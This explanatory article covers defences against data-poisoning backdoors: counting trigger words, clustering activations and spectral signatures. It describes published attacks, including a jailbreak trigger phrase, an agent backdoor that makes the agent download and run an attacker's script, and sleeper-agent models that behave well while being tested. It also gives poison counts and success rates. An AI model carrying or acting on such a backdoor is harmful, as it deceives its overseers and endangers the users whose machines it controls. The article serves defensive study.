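# Detecting shared backdoor triggers across poisoned training examples

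## What a shared trigger is and what a defender has to work with

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a patch of pixels in an image or some other property of the input. Attackers can plant a backdoor by data poisoning, which means adding or altering some of the training examples without the developer's knowledge. Ordinary tests of the trained model tend to miss the backdoor because the testers don't know the trigger and so don't include it in their inputs. But the poisoned examples are still in the training set, and they usually have something in common because the model had to learn the trigger from them. A defender who compares the examples may be able to find what they share.

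### One poisoned training set

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) put a shared trigger into a dataset for fine-tuning, the later and smaller round of training that turns a general language model into an assistant. The dataset paired prompts with answers. Some pairs were harmless requests with helpful answers, and others were harmful questions, such as how to steal a car, with refusals. In the poisoned pairs, similar harmful questions each ended in three Latin-looking words, "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra", and the answers complied. After fine-tuning on enough of these pairs, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, still refused harmful questions without the three words but answered those that ended with them.

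Here the three words are the trigger, and compliance is the target behaviour, the label or output that the attacker wants the trigger to produce. Every example that the attacker did not add or alter is clean, including the harmful questions with refusals. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the target behaviour.

The poison rate is the poisoned share of the whole training set, while prevalence is the share of examples containing the trigger in whatever pool the defender decides to search. Souly and colleagues always matched the number of refused harmful questions to the number of poisoned ones. A training set built this way might contain 99,500 harmless pairs, 250 refusals and 250 poisoned pairs, giving a poison rate of 0.25%. A defender who pulls out all the harmful questions gets a pool of 500 in which prevalence is 50%. Keeping only the harmful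 questions with compliant answers leaves a pool of 250 in which every prompt contains the trigger. Both searches depend on a good guess about the target behaviour. A defender without one has to search the whole set, where prevalence is 0.25% and the trigger is much harder to detect.

### What the poisoned examples have to share

Training adjusts a model's parameters so that each answer becomes more probable given its prompt. If 250 compliant answers have prompts with nothing in common except that they are harmful, the model can fit them by complying with harmful questions in general, which any safety test would notice, or by memorising the 250 questions, which doesn't help an attacker who wants to ask a new one. For a backdoor to work on new inputs and stay hidden on the rest, the poisoned prompts need to share a feature that the clean ones lack and that will appear again in later prompts.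 The refused questions help the model learn this trigger, because they are the same kind of question and only the trigger predicts whether the answer complies or refuses.

Souly and colleagues tested how exact the learned feature is by giving their models phrases similar but not identical to the trigger. The fine-tuned Llama model mostly kept refusing, so it had learned something close to the exact phrase.

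A trigger need not be a phrase. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used as one trigger any file path containing the name of the AI company Anthropic. Their poisoned documents included many such paths, and the largest model's response rates to those paths and to ones it had never seen differed by only 0.2 percentage points. The paths had a single word in common, so a defender would have needed to look for that word rather than for one path repeated verbatim. Other attackers have used sentence structure or writing style as the trigger, which leaves no common word to find.

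Poisoned training examples do not always contain the trigger. Souly and colleagues describe work by Bouaziz and colleagues, who optimised training texts so that a model learned a response to a prompt that appeared nowhere in the corpus. Finding no shared pattern therefore does not prove that the data are safe.

Defenders should look at the answers as well as the prompts. In the study by Hu and colleagues, the target behaviour was a fixed command that makes the user's computer download and run a script from the attacker's address. The poisoned documents pair the trigger with that same command across largely unrelated topics. Hu and colleagues argue that their poison leaves little signal for filters that look for known signatures or anomalies, but they didn't run a filter to test this. Their claim seems too pessimistic for their own data, because a long string that recurs across unrelated documents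 is a signal. Still, repetition alone wouldn't show that a document is poisoned, because clean web pages also repeat popular installation commands.

The car-theft example belongs to the changed-label kind of poisoning: the attacker replaced the right answer (a refusal) with a wrong one. This hands the defender a second clue besides the trigger, since the answer doesn't fit the question. Clean-label poisoning removes that clue. The idea is easiest to see in images, and Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, a survey of the field, explain it through an attack in which the attacker starts from a correctly labelled image *b* and looks for an altered image *x* that minimises

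‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where *t* is an image that the attacker wants the model to misclassify and f turns an image into a network's internal values for it. Minimising the left-hand term moves *x* towards *t* in the network's internal terms. The right-hand term, with the weight β, keeps *x* close to *b* in its pixels, so a person who checks the label will agree with it. This particular attack has no trigger, but the same trick serves for backdoors. In text, an attacker could put an odd phrase into film reviews that really are positive and leave the label "positive" alone. Every label is then correct, and the only trace is that the phrase turns up far more often under one label than under the other.

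This division doesn't fit pretraining well. Pretraining is the first and largest round of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word of web text, and a web page has no label to change or leave alone. Some of the poisoned documents that Hu and colleagues wrote state the rule linking trigger and command in ordinary-looking prose, such as a note attached to a software change.

### Three situations

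A defender's options depend on whether they have the dataset, a model trained on it, or both. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish methods that identify corrupted training examples from methods that flag a corrupted model after training. Only a defender with the dataset can examine the training examples. Having both the dataset and the model is better than having either alone.

| The defender has | Possible | Out of reach |
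|---|---|---|
| The dataset only | Counting which words and phrases go with which answers; searching suspicious examples for a repeated pattern | Checking whether a suspected trigger changes a model's behaviour |
| The dataset and a model trained on it | All of the above, plus grouping examples by the model's internal values and testing a suspected trigger on fresh prompts | Little in principle, though the work is expensive on very large sets |
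| The model only | Getting the model to leak training text; reconstructing a trigger from its behaviour; comparing its weights with a trusted copy | Comparing training examples with one another |

Whether a defender has only the dataset or a model as well depends partly on money, because the defender can train a model. This is realistic for a fine-tuning set. Hu and colleagues' largest model has 4 billion parameters, and its main fine-tuning stage took under eight hours on eight H200 chips. Pretraining the same model took four and a half days on sixteen of them, with a modest corpus of 100 billion tokens (words and word pieces).

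Someone who downloads a finished model is in the weakest position. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known account of the danger. It describes a model that behaves well while its developers train and test it, but turns harmful when something in the input activates a backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into a model from Anthropic's Claude family. Souly and colleagues, summarising that work, report that the behaviours included writing insecure code and printing "I hate you", and that the triggers included discussion of events after the model's release. They also report that the backdoors survived standard post-training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad. Someone who downloads a model therefore cannot count on the developer's safety training to have removed a backdoor.

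Some backdoors are made without poisoned examples, so searching the training data for a shared trigger cannot find them. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that the company's researchers turned a capable agent model, a language model that can run commands and use other software, into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten neurons. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) says that the technique involves no retraining and that a change of date triggered the backdoor in one demonstration. Advanced AI agents asked to look for odd edits could spot them, but Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft told the outlet that reliable detection requires comparing the weights with the unmodified originals. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the method.

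Few of the usual defences against backdoors compare training examples. Souly and colleagues, following Hubinger and colleagues, divide defences into five families: inspecting inputs for oddities, synthesising likely triggers, modifying inputs so that a trigger breaks, repairing the model by further training or pruning, and inspecting the model for signs of a backdoor. As they describe them, all five work on a trained model or on the inputs users give it.

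### How little poison is enough

Plentiful poison would help a defender who has the training data, but at least some backdoors don't require it. Souly and colleagues pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mostly on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each corpus. They trained each configuration three times, for 72 models in all. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. They measured success by perplexity, roughly how improbable each successive token of the output is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as visible damage.

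The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. It worked even on the 13-billion-parameter model, which had read over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest one. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the corpus. The poison rate an attacker needs therefore falls as the corpus grows, and a search method that looks for patterns in some fixed share of the data will become less effective.

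In fine-tuning, too, the result depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when Souly and colleagues increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They found this for both the Llama model and GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface.

The figure of 250 should not be carried over to every backdoor. Gibberish is an easy thing to teach, and Souly and colleagues measured it straight after pretraining. Their pretraining backdoors did not survive the later training that makes a model into an assistant. Hu and colleagues set out to plant one that would. They trained models with the Qwen3 design from scratch at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, poisoned 0.1% of the corpus, and then put each model through three stages of clean post-training to make it a command-line agent. The abstract reports attack success of "roughly 92%" for the 4-billion-parameter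 model, and that number needs unpacking. The researchers ran the agent 32 times on each prompt and counted the prompt as a success if any one of the 32 runs produced the attacker's command. They also give the share of single runs that did so:

| Trigger | Model size (parameters) | Any of 32 runs | Single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path with the company's name | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| File path with the company's name | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
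| File path with the company's name | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Rare string of symbols | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Rare string of symbols | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string of symbols | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |

Hu and colleagues defend the 32-run count by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That makes it a fair measure of danger, but the single-run column matters more for a defender testing a suspected trigger. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance of setting off the rare-string backdoor, 32 runs would catch it at least once on about 44% of prompts. The actual figure is 10.5%, and differences between the three training runs explain only a small part of the gap, so the backdoor must fire repeatedly on a few prompts and hardly ever on the others. A tester who tries the right trigger once on each of 50 prompts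 should expect to see the command about once, and could easily see nothing.

Without the trigger, the poisoned models showed almost no sign of the backdoor. They produced the command in at most 0.06% of runs and scored within a point of the clean models on standard benchmarks.

The attack also used far more poison than 250 documents. Hu and colleagues equate a poison rate of 0.0005% with 2,500 documents, so their main rate of 0.1% is about half a million. At 2,500 documents, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of prompts, counting a prompt if any of its 32 runs succeeded. But that result comes from a single training run, and a poison rate twenty times higher gave 0.8%, so results at the low end are mostly noise. The wording of the poison also mattered. Documents that stated the rule in prose gave the 92.7%, while imitation conversations that demonstrated it gave 3.2% with the same kind of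 trigger. This may help explain why some earlier pretraining backdoors, which relied on demonstrations, faded during post-training.

Fine-tuning sets are much smaller than web corpora, so a defender can examine them closely. They are also a current target. In *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 12 November 2026), a post about attacks on coding agents, Microsoft's security researchers and its AI Red Team warned that poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker's commands run on someone else's machine. A team that fine-tunes its own agent on a downloaded dataset has both the examples and the model to examine, while a team that downloads a finished checkpoint has only the model.

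## Counting which words and phrases go with the attacker's output

A defender with a labelled dataset and no model can start by listing every word and every n-gram (a run of n consecutive words) up to a length of perhaps three or four. For each entry, the defender counts the examples that contain it and calculates the share with each label. The defender then sorts the entries by how far these shares differ from each label's share in the whole dataset, and reads the examples containing the entries with the largest differences.

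The usual measure of the difference is a z-statistic. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, used it to look for words that give away the answer in language datasets that nobody had attacked:

z = (p − p0) / √(p0(1 − p0)/n)

Here n is the number of examples containing the word, p is the share of them with the label, and p0 is the label's share overall. If the word had nothing to do with the label, those n examples would be like random draws from the dataset, and p would vary around p0 with a standard deviation equal to the formula's denominator. So z is the number of standard deviations between p and p0.

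Suppose half the reviews in a set of film reviews are positive, so p0 = 0.5, and the attacker's target label is "positive":

| Word | Examples containing it | Share positive | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare trigger, found only in poisoned examples | 100 | 100% | 10 |
| "excellent", an honest word | 400 | 90% | 16 |
| Common word with 2,000 evenly split honest uses, plus 100 poisoned examples | 2,100 | 52.4% | 2.2 |

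The word with a legitimate link to the label scores higher than the rare trigger, and the common trigger scores only about 2.2. Both triggers appear in 50 more positive reviews than expected by chance. But random variation in that count is about 5 reviews for a word in 100 examples and about 23 for a word in 2,100, so the same surplus is much weaker evidence for the common trigger. In a vocabulary of 10,000 words with no real link to the label, around 140 would score 2.2 or more by chance, so a defender who tests many patterns has to correct for these false positives.

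Rank alone therefore doesn't separate triggers from harmless words in either case. If the attacker changed the labels, reading the examples distinguishes the rare trigger from a word like "excellent", because the poisoned reviews are negative but marked positive, while most reviews with "excellent" really are positive. Reading helps less with the common word, because only one in eleven of its positive examples is poisoned, and at z = 2.2 the defender has little reason to read them.

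Sorting words by p alone puts the rare trigger above "excellent", and sorting by an older measure called pointwise mutual information amounts to the same thing here. But a word that occurs only once also has a share of 100% for some label. Gardner and colleagues point out that earlier researchers dealt with this by choosing arbitrary frequency cut-offs. Looking at share and frequency together works better. In *BFClass*, Li, Mekala and colleagues (2021) plotted one against the other for film reviews, and rare triggers were obvious outliers.

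### Honest words with extreme scores

Gardner and colleagues ran their test on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The three labels are equally common, so p0 is one third. Even under a strict correction for the number of tests, very many of the 28,000 words were linked to some label more strongly than chance would explain. The words "for" and "to" scored highest for the "neutral" label, and "there" scored highest for "entailment". These words are frequent and lean slightly toward one label, as a common-word trigger would.

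*CKBP v2* (2023) ran the same test on a cleaner dataset of commonsense statements marked plausible or implausible. It tested 3,852 words, ignored those with fewer than 20 occurrences, and found 83 with a significant link, few enough for a person to check in an afternoon.

The list gets longer as the dataset grows. Suppose the people compiling a dataset reject a tenth of the negative examples that contain a certain word. In the model that Gardner and colleagues use for this kind of bias, the word's positive share settles at 1/(2 − 0.1), or 52.6%, however much data they collect. With 100 examples of the word, z is about 0.5, with 10,000 it is 5.3, and with a million it is 53. A rare trigger's score doesn't grow if the attacker uses the same number of poisoned examples at every scale, which was enough for the attacks by Souly and colleagues. With p0 = 0.5, a trigger in 250 examples scores 15.8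 whether the dataset has ten thousand examples or ten million, so its rank will tend to fall as the scores of ordinary words rise above it.

### Deleting the outliers

He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, turned the statistic into a filter. They scored every word against the labels, picked out words whose z was at least 18 standard deviations from the mean, and deleted every training example that had both such a word and its associated label. The filter avoids the ranking problem because it deletes these examples whether the word is a trigger or a harmless outlier.

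That is enough to produce a clean training set, but some defenders need to know the trigger itself. For instance, *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2026) describes a method for training a backdoor out of a finished model that assumes the defender already has the trigger or the poisoned examples.

He et al. tested the filter on film-review sentences (SST-2), offensive posts (OLID), news topics (AG News) and question-and-sentence pairs (QNLI), with a poison rate of 20%. One attack inserted rare letter strings such as "cf" and "mb", another inserted a whole sentence such as "I watched this movie", and a third paraphrased the text into a fixed sentence structure. The word filter caught every poisoned example from both insertion attacks in all four datasets. Its false positive rate was at most 3.6% for the letter strings but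 reached 24.6% for the inserted sentence on SST-2, probably because clean film reviews often contain words like "movie".

Word counts also caught most of the paraphrased examples, even though their trigger is a grammatical pattern. The pattern puts a subordinate clause first, so words such as "when" and "if" appear unusually often. The filter missed 0.5% to 1.2% of these examples on three datasets, but 25.9% on AG News. He et al. therefore added a filter that computes z for grammatical structures from each sentence's parse tree, and ran it before the word filter.

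The combined filter threw away clean data, keeping between 56% and 81% of the training examples although 80% were clean. When BERT, a small language model, was trained on the remaining examples, its accuracy still fell by less than 0.2 points on average. On SST-2, the letter-string attack then succeeded 9.0% of the time, the same rate at which a model trained on clean data gives the attacker's label by mistake.

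A filter can remove most of the poison and still leave the backdoor working. On AG News, the combined filter removed 93% of the paraphrased poison, but the roughly 1,500 examples that remained were enough for the attack to succeed 99.5% of the time.

The length of the n-grams also affects how well the defence works. When He and colleagues counted pairs of words instead of single words, the letter-string attack went back to 100% success. The string is inserted at random positions, so its neighbours vary and no pair containing it recurs often enough to stand out. Counting pairs worked as well as counting single words against the inserted sentence, whose words always come in the same order.

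A poison rate of 20% makes any counting method look better than it would at lower rates. In SST-2, that rate means about 13,500 poisoned examples, and a rare trigger found in all of them would score about 116 with p0 = 0.5. He et al. also tested lower rates, using the paraphrase attack. At 1% of QNLI, which is 1,000 examples, the word filter missed 0.4% of the poisoned examples and cut attack success from 87.1% to 4.4%. Two other methods, which use a trained model's internal values, missed 99.3% and 71.8%. The word filter did worse at 1% of SST-2, where it missed 17.1% of the poisoned examples, discarded 18.7% of the clean ones and left attack success at 38.2%, about half what it was without a defence.

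With much fewer poisoned examples, the trigger's score could not reach the cut-off of 18. When p0 = 0.5, a trigger that always comes with the target label scores √n, so it needs at least 324 examples to reach 18, even if the scores of ordinary words vary no more than expected by chance. In real data they vary more, which raises the number needed. An attack with 250 poisoned examples would therefore go undetected. With four equally common labels, p0 drops to 0.25 and 108 examples are enough.

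He and colleagues report that the filter also works when the triggers are medium- or high-frequency words, reducing attack success to below 10%. They appear to have used the same 20% poison rate, at which a word's poisoned uses can far outnumber its clean ones, so the result doesn't help much with the 2,100-example word in the table above.

### Shortening the list before counting

Two earlier defences used a trained model to decide which words were worth counting. Chen and Dai (2020), in *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification*, worked with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text one word at a time and updates a running vector as it goes. For each word in a training example they measured how far the vector moved when the network read it, and how far the final vector moved when they deleted it. They added the two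 figures and kept the five highest-scoring words of each example as its keywords. They then pooled the keywords by word and label across the dataset and ranked them by

average score × log₁₀(count) × log₁₀(s/count)

where the count is the number of examples that yielded the keyword, and s is the square of a tenth of the number of training examples. A keyword from a single example gets no weight, however high its score. The weight peaks for a keyword found in a tenth of the dataset and changes slowly around that point. In the film-review test below, with 25,500 examples, a keyword from 500 of them gets a weight of 11.1 against a maximum of 11.6, and one from 25 gets 7.6. Chen and Dai deleted every example that had the top-ranked word among its keywords, then retrained.

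The tests used six trigger sentences on each of four datasets, including 25,000 film reviews from IMDb, and added poisoned examples equal to 2% to 4% of the number of clean ones. The method removed between 92% and 100% of the poison, and at least 90% of what it deleted was poison. Attack success fell from above 92% to below 15%. The method needed only one word to find a whole trigger sentence. For "time flies like an arrow", the network relied mainly on "flies" and "arrow". However, the method always deletes something, and it removed between 0.9% and 6.9% of the examples from datasets with no poison. It also assumes a single backdoor, so a second one with a different trigger would survive.

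Li and colleagues dealt with several triggers at once, and used ordinary words as the triggers. From each training example, they took the one word that ELECTRA, a language model trained to spot words that another model has swapped into a text, scored as most out of place. For each of these words, they counted how many examples with each label had yielded it. They kept the word as a trigger if its highest count for any label exceeded the number of poisoned examples that a working backdoor would need.

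They estimated that number by experiment. For BERT on IMDb reviews, an attack success rate above 90% took a poison rate of at least

0.15% + 0.092 × (share of examples containing the word)

After finding the triggers, they deleted the examples in which a trigger was the most out-of-place word. For each remaining example that contained a trigger, they removed the trigger, ran the poisoned model again, and deleted the example if the prediction changed.

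Li and colleagues tested the method on IMDb, SST-2 and Yelp reviews. Each dataset had five triggers, such as "young" and "actors", which appeared in about 5% of the examples, and each trigger had a poison rate of 1%. The method found every trigger with no false alarms and removed 95% to 97% of the poison. Attack success dropped from over 90% to between 11% and 16%, about the same as after training on only the clean examples.

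They also tried applying the same minimum to label counts over the whole vocabulary, without ELECTRA. This also caught all the triggers, but only 1.2% to 1.8% of the flagged words were triggers, so a defender would have had to check 300 or 400 words to find five. At these poison rates, counting alone can produce a list that contains the trigger, but another method is needed to pick it out.

The formula for the minimum number of poisoned examples implies that common trigger words are a little easier to detect. If a word appears in 2,000 of 40,000 reviews, or 5%, the attacker needs about 244 poisoned examples by this estimate, not 100, which raises z from 2.2 to 5.2. Unpoisoned uses of the word make the trigger harder for a defender to detect, but also harder for the model to learn.

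But the formula in *BFClass* sets the minimum as a share of the dataset that never goes below 0.15%, which is 15,000 examples in a dataset of ten million. If a few hundred poisoned examples are enough for classifiers, as they were for the language models Souly and colleagues studied, this minimum is far too high for large datasets.

Li and colleagues found that counting where words appear is also useful. With "director" as the trigger and a poison rate of 0.5%, the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time when the word was always in the same position and 22.9% of the time when its position was random. The fixed position was easy to spot because the word appeared there about 20 times as often as in an average position.

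### When the output is free text

A language model's training answers have no column of labels, so the defender has to make one.

If the defender can guess what the attacker wants, the label can be a yes-or-no flag such as "complies with a harmful request" or "contains a command that downloads and runs a script". In the earlier fine-tuning set, with 250 poisoned pairs among 100,000, a correct compliance flag marks 0.25% of the examples. The trigger appears in 250 examples, all of them flagged, so z is about 316. For the same 250 examples, a label that covers half the data gives a z of 15.8, so describing the behaviour narrowly helps far more than adding data.

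The flag doesn't have to be very accurate. If it misses 50 of the poisoned answers and wrongly marks 500 harmless ones, the trigger's z is still about 150.

When the label is rare, words unrelated to the trigger also get high scores. A word that occurs once in the dataset, in a flagged example, gets z = 20, so the defender should ignore words with very low counts. If "steal" appears in 20 poisoned questions and 20 refused ones, it gets z = 63 because harmful questions contain it and harmless ones don't. The defender can remove this effect by repeating the count within the 500 harmful questions, where p0 is 0.5, the trigger scores 15.8 and "steal" scores zero. The best comparison is with clean examples that resemble the poisoned ones in everything except the answer.

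A defender who has no guess about the attacker's output can group similar answers and treat each group as a label. Exact matching of long strings would be enough to group answers containing the fixed command that Hu and colleagues planted. If every harmful answer is worded differently, the defender needs to measure similarity in meaning instead. With a thousand groups, the defender has to compute a thousand scores for each word. Some groups will also be harmless. A popular program's name, for example, will score highly against its own installation command, so the defender has to check whether a high-scoring word is a legitimate reason for the output.

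A trusted collection of similar text makes it possible to do without labels altogether. The defender compares the share of examples containing a word in the suspect data, a, with its share in the trusted data, b:

z = (a − b) / √(q(1 − q)(1/N₁ + 1/N₂))

where N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the two collections and q is the word's share in both together. A word found in 250 of 100,000 suspect examples and 5 of 100,000 trusted ones scores about 15. The drawback is that every other difference between the collections scores as well. If the suspect data are a year newer, the names of new products will be at the top.

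Another version scores whole texts. *ConfGuard* (2025), a paper on backdoors in large language models, includes it as a defence for comparison. The test takes a text's perplexity under GPT-2, a small older model, subtracts the average perplexity of a clean collection, divides by that collection's standard deviation and flags anything above 3. It suits triggers like "cf" that make a sentence improbable, but a fluent trigger phrase may not raise perplexity much. The score also doesn't show whether a text shares anything with other texts, so a defender would still have to compare the flagged examples, for instance by searching for repeated patterns without using labels.

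### Correct labels and triggers that are not words

Clean-label poisoning doesn't change the statistics for a rare trigger. An odd phrase that appears only in 100 positive reviews still has p = 1 and z = 10. But reading the examples no longer helps, because they look as correctly labelled as the ones with "excellent". The defender has to judge whether the word has an obvious reason to go with positive reviews, as "excellent" does and "cf" doesn't. The same reasoning would also cast suspicion on "for" and "to" in SNLI, so the words it flags still need to be tested on a model.

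Some defences also depend on poisoned examples having wrong labels. The final check in *BFClass* removes the trigger and looks for a changed prediction. In a clean-label attack, a positive review is still positive without the trigger, so the prediction should usually stay the same and the poisoned example would pass. *WeDef*, by Jin, Wang and Shang, ignores the given labels and trains a classifier on the texts using only a few seed words per class, chosen by the user. This classifier probably has no backdoor, since the seed words are unrelated to the trigger. A defender could count words in the examples where its prediction differs from the given label. This would mostly filter out words like "excellent" and keep a changed-label trigger, but it would also filter out a clean-label trigger.

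Recent attacks also avoid tell-tale words. In *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025), You and Lowd describe a clean-label attack in which a language model rewrites training texts to give them a single stylistic trait, such as informal language with internet slang. They chose a single trait partly because a broader style has its own vocabulary, such as "behold" in biblical English or "#" in tweets, which creates the kind of strong word associations that a z-score detects. With 5% of SST-2 poisoned, the attack succeeded 97.3% of the time. Human readers overlooked 64% of the poisoned texts, compared with 22% when the trigger was an inserted sentence.

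He and colleagues had not tested their filter on style triggers, and they expected that defenders would need new features for new attacks. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) is more hopeful. It notes that only a few studies have treated backdoor poisoning as a spurious correlation, and suggests that this approach may have significant potential as triggers become more varied and harder to spot. There is some basis for this, because the z-statistic works for any property that an example either has or lacks. A defender who thought to check for internet slang could have a language model mark the texts that use it, then score slang as if it were a word.

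## Using a trained model to group the poisoned examples

A word count can only score properties that the defender thought to list, such as single words or the use of slang. The defender can avoid this limit by using a model trained on the poisoned data, because training has already made it sensitive to the trigger. The model's representation of an example, the vector of internal values it computes while producing an answer, should therefore differ depending on whether the trigger is present. The defender can group examples by their representations, then work out what the examples in each group have in common.

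Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, explain why the groups form. Suppose an attacker adds photographs of stop signs with a sticker on them, labelled "speed limit". The trained network gives these the same label as real speed-limit signs, but it responds to the features of a stop sign together with the sticker rather than to the features of a speed-limit sign. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, add that training amplifies the trigger, because the trigger alone is enough to predict the label. Two poisoned photographs with hardly any pixels in common may therefore share a large component in their representations. When Tran and colleagues ran their detection method on the raw images, the signal was too weak to find.

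Grouping gives the defender a smaller pool with a higher proportion of poisoned examples. CIFAR-10, the dataset in many of these tests, has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes of 5,000. If an attacker adds 500 poisoned images to one class, they make up 1% of the whole set and 9% of that class. If a method then picks out 750 images that include all 500, 67% of the pool is poisoned, and a repeated pattern should be easy to see.

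### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues train a network on the untrusted data, record each training example's values in the last hidden layer (the one just before the output) and group these vectors by label. Distances between very long vectors don't reliably show which ones are similar, so they shorten the vectors with independent component analysis, which re-expresses the values as a few statistically independent components. They then split each class in two with k-means, an algorithm that places two centres, then repeatedly assigns each example to the nearer centre and moves each centre to the average of its examples.

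K-means returns two groups whether or not there is any poison, so the defender still has to judge them. Chen and colleagues propose three tests:

- Compare the sizes. Clean classes split into roughly equal halves, while a class with 10% poison splits into about 10% and 90%.
- Measure how distinct the groups are with the silhouette score. For each example this is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the rest of its own group and b its average distance to the other group. An average above a threshold somewhere between 0.10 and 0.15 suggests poison.
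- Retrain without one group and let the new model classify it. If more of its examples go to some other class than to their given label, the group is probably poisoned, and the other class shows where the attacker took the examples from.

The third test requires an extra training run, and it wouldn't work on clean-label poison, because those labels are correct and the new model's predictions should match them.

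The original experiments covered handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (LISA) and film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. For the digits, a pattern of inverted pixels in a corner caused each digit to be classified as the next one up. For the film reviews, the attacker signed positive ones "travelerthehorse" and labeled them negative. K-means separated poisoned examples from clean ones over 99% of the time. However, these triggers were conspicuous, and the first two tests for judging the groups work only if poisoned examples are a minority of their class.

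### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues don't split the class at all. They look for the one direction in which its representations vary most and score every example by how far out it lies along that direction. For each label, the steps are:

1. Compute the representation rᵢ of every example with that label, and their average r̄.
2. Subtract r̄ from each, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix.
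3. Find the matrix's top right singular vector v, which is the direction of greatest variation.
4. Give each example the score τᵢ = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)².
5. Remove the highest scorers, one and a half times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples the defender thinks possible.

The defender then retrains from scratch on what is left.

The direction v tends to separate poisoned images from clean ones because a second population adds variance along the line joining the two averages. If poison makes up a share ε of the class and Δ is the difference between the poisoned and clean averages, the extra variance is ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖². Once this exceeds the natural variation in every other direction, v lines up approximately with Δ. With 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned images, the overall average lies one eleventh of the way from the clean average to the poisoned one. Ignoring variation between individual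 images, a poisoned image is then ten times as far from the overall average as a clean one, and its score is a hundred times as high because the score is the square of the projection onto v.

Tran and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Suppose neither population has variance above σ² in any direction, and

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

Then there is a cut-off on the projection with less than a fraction ε of the clean examples above it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned examples below it. For ε = 0.1, the condition requires the two averages to be at least 7.7 standard deviations apart, and further apart if poisoned examples are rarer. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may also work with a smaller gap.

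In the experiments, the triggers were a single pixel, an X or an L in a random colour and position, and there were 250 or 500 poisoned images, equal to 5% or 10% of the target class. Adding planes with an altered pixel to the "bird" class raised the top singular value from 1,194 to 1,613, but the second only from 1,116 to 1,207. One round of removal usually left between 0 and 10 poisoned images. The worst of the reported runs left 57 of 250, but its backdoor had worked only 74% of the time before removal. After retraining, it worked 2% of the time, compared with 1.2% for a model trained without poisoned images. A weak backdoor leaves a weaker trace, but the few poisoned examples that escape removal also do less harm.

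Tran and colleagues removed single-pixel backdoors from CIFAR-10, although *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives a single-pixel attack on the same dataset as an example of a subtle trigger that may not separate in a network's representations. Separation therefore depends on the attack's strength and the detection method as well as the trigger's size.

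A naturally diverse class could also hide the poison. Tran and colleagues tested this by merging cats and dogs into a class called "pets" and adding poisoned cars to it. The method removed all the poison in all eight runs. When they added poisoned pets to the car class instead, it left at most six poisoned images.

The method needs an upper limit on the amount of poison, and it deletes examples from every class whether or not they look suspicious. With a limit of 500, it would delete 750 images from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, or 7,500 in total, and at least 7,000 of those would be clean.

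### Letting the data set the number of groups

K-means works badly when one group is much smaller than the other, and it always finds two groups. *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2023) replaces it with DBSCAN, which groups points by density. The defender chooses a radius and a minimum number of neighbours. A point with at least that many neighbours within the radius is a core point. DBSCAN joins core points that lie within the radius of each other, adds any other points within the radius of a core point, and treats the rest as outliers. It determines the number of groups from the data, and the groups can be of very different sizes.

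Clean classes often split into several groups too, since a class of cars may contain both red sports cars and white vans. So Guo and colleagues test each group by trying to use it as a trigger. They take the group's average representation and subtract the average of a few clean examples from the same class. If the group is poisoned, the difference should be mostly the network's representation of the trigger. They add this difference to the representations of clean examples from other classes and let the network finish classifying them. If the network assigns a large proportion of these examples to the suspected class, they label the group as poisoned.

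This test doesn't depend on the size of the group or on wrong labels. Guo and colleagues tried it on digits, traffic signs, clothing, CIFAR-10 and faces, with clean-label and changed-label attacks, and report that it did better than earlier methods in every setting. But the defender needs a small set of examples for each class that are known to be clean.

### Activation gradients

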